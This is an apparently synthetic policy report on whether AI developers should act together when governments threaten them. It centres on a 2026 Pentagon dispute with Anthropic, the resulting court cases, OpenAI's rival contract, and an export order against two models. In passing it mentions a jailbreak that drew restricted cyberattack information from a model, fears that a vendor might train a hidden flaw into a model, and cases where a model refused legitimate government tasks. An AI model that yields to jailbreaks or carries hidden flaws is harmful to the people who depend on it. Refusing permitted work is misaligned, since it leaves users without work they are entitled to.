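# Should AI Developers Respond Together When Governments Threaten Them? Options, Precedents and the Making of Industry Norms

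## What counts as a government threat, and what would a common response be?

Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell to businesses, the public and governments. Unlike other customers, a government writes the laws its suppliers must follow, and it can investigate those suppliers, shut them out of markets or order them to deliver. When it uses those powers against one developer, the others can stay out of the dispute, take the business their rival loses, or respond together.

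OpenAI, Google and xAI faced that choice in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" terms for its model Claude. Such terms let a government use a model for any legal purpose, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic had two red lines, or uses it would not permit for any customer: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, the department was also negotiating with the other three companies about classified work on the same terms. One official acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks.

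Whether the other three should have treated that fight as their own business depends partly on what kind of pressure it was.

### Laws, bargaining, enforcement and threats

In this report, a government threat is a state's announcement that it will harm a company unless the company does something that no general law requires. It is easy to confuse with three more ordinary kinds of pressure.

A general law binds every company of a given kind, and a legislature passes it in public. If Congress forbade AI developers to limit military uses of their models, a fine for keeping such limits would not be a threat in this sense, even if the company strongly objected.

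A customer may bargain for different terms and take its money elsewhere if it doesn't get them. The Pentagon also had a buyer's reason for its position. Officials told Axios that the military could not work with a supplier if the military had to litigate individual uses. Anthropic never disputed the government's right to walk away. Its lawyer told an appeals court that a dissatisfied government can choose not to buy the model, as Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

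Enforcement means pursuing a breach of an existing rule the same way the state would pursue anyone else's. It is coercive, and no government could function without it.

The ultimatum of 24 February went further than any of these. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's executives until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. No general law required Anthropic to drop its limits, and the threatened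 harm was much larger than the loss of a customer.

A government action can be a threat and still be legal, or even justified. Legislatures deliberately granted some of the powers that governments threaten to use, and a state may have good reasons to use them.

### How American courts tell persuasion from coercion

US courts have spent sixty years on a narrower question, which is when an official's request to a private business amounts to an order. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to "encourage morality in youth". The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, but it wrote to distributors on official stationery, listing publications it considered objectionable for under-18s, thanking them for their cooperation and usually reminding them of its duty to recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists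 to the police. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, had received at least 35 notices by the time of the lawsuit, and a local officer usually visited after a notice arrived to ask what the firm had done. The firm stopped filling orders, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers, four of which sued.

Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice. Silverstein could have ignored every letter without breaking a law, but the Court held that this made no difference, since people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court still allowed officials to talk privately with a business to help it comply with a valid law. Justice Harlan, in dissent, thought that substantial firms with competent lawyers could resist the commission and test its opinion in court. His objection applies more strongly to an AI developer worth hundreds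 of billions of dollars than to a book wholesaler, although the developer also has far more to lose while it waits for a ruling.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who had real power over insurers as head of the New York department that regulates them. At that stage of the case, the Court had to take the account of the National Rifle Association (NRA) as true. In that account, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, discussed technical infractions that were common across the industry, and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. Two months later, she wrote to insurers and banks about the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

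All nine justices held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Their test asks whether the official's conduct, viewed in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action", with the aim of punishing or suppressing speech. Four guideposts help a judge to answer:

- the official's wording and tone
- her regulatory authority
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
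- whether she referred to adverse consequences

No single one decides the matter. An offer to look the other way can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute.

*Vullo* may be of limited help to an AI company. Justice Jackson pointed out in a concurring opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because enforcing any law involves some. The plaintiff has to show how the coercion injured its speech, and a red line in a contract is not obviously speech. A plaintiff can also establish the principle and still lose its claim for damages, as the NRA did against Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages where earlier law had not clearly forbidden what they did (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in February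 2026, eight years after the meeting with Lloyd's (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

### When the state is also the buyer

In both cases, the official pressuring a business was not its customer. The test gives much less guidance when the official is one. *Vullo* treats an inducement as potentially coercive, but every offer of a contract is an inducement, and nobody wants judges to treat all procurement as coercion. Courts also allow a government more latitude towards its contractors than towards the general public. Under the *Pickering* framework, courts weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its own operations.

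Two federal courts disagree about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic or was in a contract dispute with it. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had used sovereign power, so *Pickering* did not apply. The government had barred Anthropic from every agency and told military contractors to stop all business with it, even non-military business. It had also made a public example of the company, a tactic that works by deterring others. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 on a parallel designation under a different statute and found a contract dispute and no retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

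The two courts drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. The department kept dealing with Anthropic after the company published its views on AI safety, and the D.C. Circuit took this as a sign that those views were not the motive. The California judge noted that an under secretary had emailed "I think we are very close here" the day after the formal designation, and concluded that the department did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

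The conflict comes partly from the statutes. The one before the California court covers an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may "manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates a system when it trains restrictions into Claude, and that what counts for this purpose is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge warned that this reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

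Competitors don't have to know whether the government retaliated before deciding how to react. Retaliation depends on the government's motive, but outsiders can observe whether the government said it would harm a company unless the company made a concession that no general law required. The meeting of 24 February fits that description on either court's view.

A better objection on the government's side is that exclusion may be protection rather than punishment. If the Pentagon honestly feared that a restricted model would fail in the field, removing it would be prudent, and warning the supplier first would be a courtesy. The D.C. Circuit found the fear reasonable. The California judge thought it inconsistent with Hegseth's suggestion that he might declare the same company essential to national defence. That reasoning seems a little too quick, because Claude was then the only model in the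 military's classified systems, and a buyer who depends on one supplier can both need the product and fear the supplier's veto. Still, the ultimatum tied the designation to whether the company signed a contract, which looks more like leverage than a finding about risk.

### What a state can do to an AI developer

The levers differ mainly in how far the harm spreads beyond the original disagreement.

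- It can end a contract. The company loses that revenue (in Anthropic's case an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years) and keeps its other customers. Taken alone this is bargaining.
- It can exclude the company from supply chains. One US statute, section 3252 of title 10, keeps a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can potentially reach all federal contracts. Lawfare counted a single publicly reported use of these powers before the Anthropic case. Exclusion spreads through clauses in other firms' contracts, which forbid them to use the product in performing government work. Since it is unclear whether that covers, say, an accounting tool with Claude inside it, the National Law Review expects that some contractors may drop the product altogether.
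- It can impose export controls, so that the company needs a licence before it sends listed technology abroad. US rules can also treat showing such technology to a foreign employee at home as an export, which would bring the control inside a developer's own offices.
- It can invoke the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 from the Korean War. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them first, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Typically the government jumps the queue: the company fills the defence order and then serves everyone else, in the description that Schadlow gives in *Rebooting Defense Production Act*. Hegseth's idea was more ambitious, since he wanted a version of the product that Anthropic did not offer.
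- It can investigate. Large companies nearly always have some infraction to find, and the legal bills and bad publicity arrive long before any verdict. *Vullo* shows how an official can trade leniency on one matter for obedience on another.
- It can block the service, by ordering network operators and app stores to stop carrying it. This works even on a company with no office or assets in the country, at the price of annoying the state's own citizens and businesses who use it.
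- It can put pressure on local staff. Police can question or detain employees who have no say in the decision, while the executives who do are safe abroad.

Officials can also threaten to use powers the state does not have. On 27 February Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The California judge later found that Section 3252 does not authorise such a ban, but a contractor reading the announcement that evening had to decide whether to risk its business by assuming the ban was unlawful.

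### Five forms of common response

A common response is any arrangement by which competing companies meet a government threat in the same or a coordinated way. It doesn't require a signed agreement or defiance. Four developers that all accepted "any lawful use" terms after consulting each other would also be responding in common. The response does have to come from the companies. Dozens of OpenAI and Google staff filed an amicus brief (a written argument from people who are not parties to the case) in support of Anthropic, but Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) makes clear that they did so in a personal capacity, and their employers were free to go on negotiating.

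From weakest to strongest, by how much they ask of the companies that the government has not threatened, the forms are these:

1. Disclosure. Companies tell one another, or the public, what the government demanded. It costs little, and it makes it harder for an official to tell each company that the others have already agreed. Speaking publicly may also bring legal protection: the California ruling rested on Anthropic's public statements, and a company that refuses in silence would have a weaker claim of retaliation.
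2. A shared procedure. Every company handles demands in the same way, for instance by insisting on a written request that cites a legal authority, having lawyers review it and allowing a fixed time before any answer. Each still decides for itself whether to comply.
3. Shared red lines. Every company refuses the same uses, so the government cannot get them by changing supplier.
4. A pledge not to replace. Competitors promise not to take over work that a rival lost for refusing a government demand.
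5. Shared losses. Competitors compensate the punished company, through a common legal fund, say, or by covering part of its lost revenue, much as a strike fund supports workers who have walked out.

A company could adopt either the third or the fourth form without the other. A rival with the same red lines as Anthropic could still take over all the uncontroversial work, such as translation, logistics and slide-making, and the government would have punished Anthropic while losing little itself. A company with no objection to autonomous weapons could still promise not to profit from a competitor's punishment, since it might be the next target.

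In February 2026, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged the leading developers both to reject the Pentagon's terms together and not to fill the gap that Anthropic would leave. It argued that because so few frontier models exist, the companies have leverage if they use it collectively. Hegseth was counting on them not to act together. He told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and xAI had by then reportedly signed an agreement for classified use without restrictions.

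## What did Anthropic and its rivals do when the Pentagon made its threat?

When Hegseth talked of replacing Claude in February 2026, his department had already built it into much of its work. Defence and intelligence agencies started using the model in 2024. In March 2025 the department began to use Claude Gov, a version Anthropic made for national security customers and delivered through partner companies. These facts come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), the best public record of the dispute because the judge relied mostly on evidence that neither side contested.

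The department seemed happy with Anthropic. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But those terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

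Anthropic had no good way to enforce either ban. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once it was running on military systems. If an analyst had used Claude to sift through Americans' location data, Anthropic would probably never have found out.

In September 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop the two bans while they were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The date comes from a later Anthropic petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

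On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the demand into policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI procurement contracts. OpenAI, Google and xAI could then expect the same clause, whatever happened to Anthropic.

### From emails to a blacklist

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses. The judge described the private talks as respectful throughout. Amodei presented the limits as advice about what Anthropic's models could safely do, and offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. In public both sides were blunter. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to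 fight wars".

Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on 24 February, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He complained that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department, but he did not claim that the model was insecure. Officials sent a "best and final offer" the following night, according to Common Dreams, citing CBS News. Anthropic replied that the new wording made "virtually no progress" on either limit but said it was still willing to negotiate, as Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported.

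On 26 February, Amodei (2026) publicly refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and gave a separate argument for each limit. He thought the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology, so a promise to stay within the law did not reassure him. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, across the whole population.

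His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly that current models were too unreliable to run them. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He had offered joint research on reliability, but the department had not accepted. So the weapons limit could presumably lapse as the models improve, while the surveillance limit would make sense until Congress changed the law.

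At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as Defense would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and his ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

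Civilian agencies obeyed almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that Friday, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended it from a shared AI service. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive a written determination dated 3 March until 19 March. The company had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes with different routes of appeal.

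### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic refused. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon said the dispute was about who sets the limits. Hegseth wrote that the armed forces answer to the President and the American people, and that a company that writes its own limits into a military contract is seizing a veto over operations.

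The department said it had no wish to cross the two limits, but it would not put them in writing. Its best explanation is the one officials had given Axios, that they did not want to argue with a supplier over individual uses.

Michael's memorandum contained four complaints about Anthropic's conduct:

- Its terms of service restricted the military more than the law does.
- It had asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
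- It had exploited the negotiations for publicity and grown "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although the existing terms clearly allowed that use.

He added a technical fear that Anthropic might disable the model, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a war.

Some of this had a real basis. Michael later explained that "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may well have meant this as a concession, but a commander would have good reason to dislike it.

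The complaint about the operation was weaker, since it rested on one unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

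During the litigation, the government dropped its concern that Anthropic might shut down its models in the middle of a war. Michael repeated the concern in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later, and the government's lawyers eventually accepted that Anthropic had no access to models already deployed. They worried instead that the company might train a hidden flaw into the next version. The judge pointed out that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that any AI vendor could in theory introduce such a flaw.

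The Pentagon's case is stronger if it doesn't depend on sabotage or a back door. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge underrated the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A planner who can't be sure whether a model will do a lawful task has a problem even if the vendor is entirely honest. This is a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons systems. It is a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that ban.

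### xAI and OpenAI sign

xAI had reportedly accepted classified work without restrictions before the ultimatum. That made OpenAI's and Google's answers more important, because a government with one willing supplier is in a weaker position than a government with three.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said before the deadline that his company shared Anthropic's red lines. Employees at Google and OpenAI asked for more in two letters, though neither could commit their employers to anything. Hundreds of people at the two companies signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They argued that the department was playing the companies off against each other and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. They asked their leaders to put aside their rivalry and refuse the two uses together. Separately, more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's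 chief scientist, to ask for similar limits on its Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

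The contract nevertheless lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had refused. Its limits depend largely on existing rules. The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where the law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The department could change its policy, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. In the clauses OpenAI published, however, only the department's directive on autonomous weapons carries a date.

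OpenAI relied more on controlling the technology itself. Its models run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone. The company decides which safety systems surround them, runs software to check that nobody crosses the red lines, and keeps engineers with security clearances involved. It claimed that this made its limits more enforceable than those in Anthropic's earlier contract. The claim has some merit, given how little Anthropic could see. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected to it, so the cloud restriction isn't enough without the monitoring and the contract.

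These safeguards are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fears. Michael had warned about a vendor that could interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic could do nothing to a deployed model, while OpenAI kept the right to run and update its own safety systems around a live one. The Pentagon accepted that from OpenAI on the same day that it cut Anthropic off, so technical control alone can't explain the different treatment. The department may have cared more about the words "all lawful purposes", trusted OpenAI more, or wanted to punish Anthropic for arguing in public, but the contract doesn't show which.

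Many users disliked the deal and rallied to Anthropic, pushing the Claude app above ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman and his colleagues took questions from the public on X. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance. The first version had forbidden only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. The revision bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and expressly covers personal data bought from commercial sources, the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using the service. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberately" still leave some room, since an analyst could collect a good deal about Americans while looking for something else.

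OpenAI spoke up for its rival. It said in a statement that it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. But OpenAI also used the statement to promote itself at Anthropic's expense, for example by claiming that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

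In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" and accused both of lying about them. He also wrote that he thought Anthropic was out of favour because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept its red lines.

### Google, Microsoft and the trade associations

Google's position is less clear. The public pressure came from its staff. One Google scientist's post on X prompted Parnell's denial about mass surveillance. These individuals' views should not be taken as the company's.

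Microsoft reportedly filed a brief in its own name in the California case in March, asking the court to suspend the designation. If so, it took a larger risk than its competitors, because it is a big government contractor.

Other companies found it easier to act through trade associations. The Information Technology Industry Council wrote to Hegseth in early March to express concern about using a supply chain risk designation in a procurement dispute. In the appeals court, TechNet (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic with that council and two other associations. Associations of government contractors also filed a brief in California, where they described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They feared that their members could be next, without any prior "findings or process". The passages the judge quoted from their brief are about uncertainty for business. A company could agree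 with them without objecting to autonomous weapons, which probably helped the associations find common ground.

Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March and again in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In court in California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could be misused.

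These briefs had some effect. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the government's conduct would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The California judge cited the employees' and trade associations' briefs on that point, but the government had not disputed it, so the briefs probably didn't decide the case.

The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) list fifteen groups of outside supporters for Anthropic, including 149 former judges, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians. The only outside supporter listed for the government is Thayer. No frontier developer appears under its own name.

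### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a court decides the case. The order suspended Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the designation under section 3252. It did not require the department to use Claude, and officials could still lawfully switch to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause of the order.

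On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they considered a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" less serious than having courts manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. They also agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* explained that the ruling left Anthropic without its Pentagon work but still able to serve other agencies. Contractors could use Claude outside their work for the Pentagon.

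At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg reported. That worry applies to every large language model, including those made by the companies that had signed.

Lin made her final ruling in the Northern District of California on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had violated due process by punishing the company without giving it a chance to answer. She thought a chance to answer would have helped, because the designation rested on a mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models that the company could easily have corrected. The statute also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and she found no evidence that he had.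 Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with its claims against some agencies.

In that case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing on 27 February. Hegseth's ultimatum had implied the opposite, and he might well have dropped the matter if Anthropic had agreed. But if a government claims to distrust a company's character rather than its terms, the company can't be sure that giving in would prevent punishment.

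The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in the overseas operation had left officials unsure that the model would perform as expected. Because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual ...", the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

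Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He saw no retaliation, since the company had refused a contract term that the department considered essential. He thought the department had satisfied due process by promptly notifying the company and letting it contest the decision afterwards.

The two courts viewed Anthropic's limits differently. Lin treated the military limits as written promises that the company could not enforce by technical means, while Katsas treated them as something it could train into the model. There is evidence for both views, since Anthropic could not alter a deployed model but it alone trained the next one. The best-documented case of refusals in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the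 agency to fix the problem. The case shows that refusals can interfere with legitimate government work, but it is fairly weak evidence about how the military's version would behave in combat.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the statute to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for use against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so her warning about other contractors also applies to Anthropic's rivals, including OpenAI, which insisted on keeping its safety systems.

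On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover every government contractor, bypassed the statute's safeguards, departed from the circuit's due process precedents and overlooked plain evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words supported a different one. According to Foretek, the government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

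Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

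### Support in court, substitution in the market

Anthropic's rivals spoke in support of it, and their employees and trade associations supported it in court, but the rivals also took its place in the market or were ready to. xAI and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon on terms that allowed every lawful use. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

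OpenAI's motives are less certain than its conduct. It said that it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and that the military needed good models. It also gained a customer that its competitor had just lost, so it may have had a commercial motive too. Signing on the day of the deadline is consistent with either motive.

Amodei and Michael were still exchanging draft clauses on 4 March, so OpenAI's agreement came while Anthropic was still negotiating. The agreement probably weakened Anthropic's bargaining position by giving the Pentagon an alternative for classified work. It may instead have helped the talks by showing both sides wording they could accept, and Michael's optimism on 4 March is consistent with that. But Anthropic had already rejected the central phrase, and the two sides did not reach a deal.

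The government also did not replace Anthropic completely. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered first for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials in several agencies. Amodei held talks with the White House that Anthropic called productive, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. The government had declared that it did not need Anthropic's technology, but it was soon looking for ways to get more of it. By then Lin's injunction had restored Anthropic's access to civilian agencies, and Lin attributed the company's continued growth to that order. None of the companies that shared Anthropic's red lines had given up any business on its behalf.

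## What can a threatened company do on its own?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand and later sued. In June it obeyed a Commerce Department order within hours, although it thought the order was wrong. It had its models back in less than three weeks. Both choices are defensible, because different ways of responding to a government suit different conditions.

A threatened company can comply, comply while adding safeguards, negotiate in private, refuse, speak publicly, sue or leave the market. Most companies combine several of these.

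### Giving way, with or without conditions

A company can comply to end the matter quickly, provided only that it can accept what the government wants. Complying is sometimes right because the government is right about the risk. Most of the drawbacks come later, when officials have learned that a short deadline works on this company and can tell its competitors that someone has already agreed, as Hegseth could after xAI reportedly signed.

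Complying with safeguards means conceding the government's main demand and limiting the damage by other means, as OpenAI did with its cloud-only deployment for the Pentagon. The company needs some control over the product after delivery and a customer who will tolerate that control. Contractual safeguards are weaker than technical ones. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy argued that OpenAI could force the government to keep its word only by walking away, which Anthropic had also assumed it was free to do. She is right about written promises but somewhat understates the value of technical safeguards, since software can block a request without anyone ending a contract. Rivals may get the same safeguards if they ask, though any still holding out lose bargaining power.

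Private negotiation lets both sides change their minds without embarrassment. It works best when the company has something the government wants and can withstand a delay. But competitors can't see what the company conceded, so when the government threatens them too, they can't tell whether an official is describing the earlier deal accurately.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic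 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A week before the release, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release testing and explicitly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly warned senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Officials called Anthropic the next day. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow gap in the safeguards, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

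The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

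Anthropic also objected publicly that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) did not justify recalling a product, and that if the government applied that standard evenly, no frontier developer could release anything new. But the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

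Officials first asked for something that no general law required, then issued an export order, which looks like enforcement of an existing law. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls reluctantly when he refused. On Sacks's account, the controls were the penalty for turning down an informal request. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. It is unclear whether officials mentioned the penalty on the phone.

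### Too many reasons

Officials gave several explanations for the order, and they don't fit together well. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks cited the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks.

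A senior official also blamed Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Anthropic brushed off their concerns and that its chief executive was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

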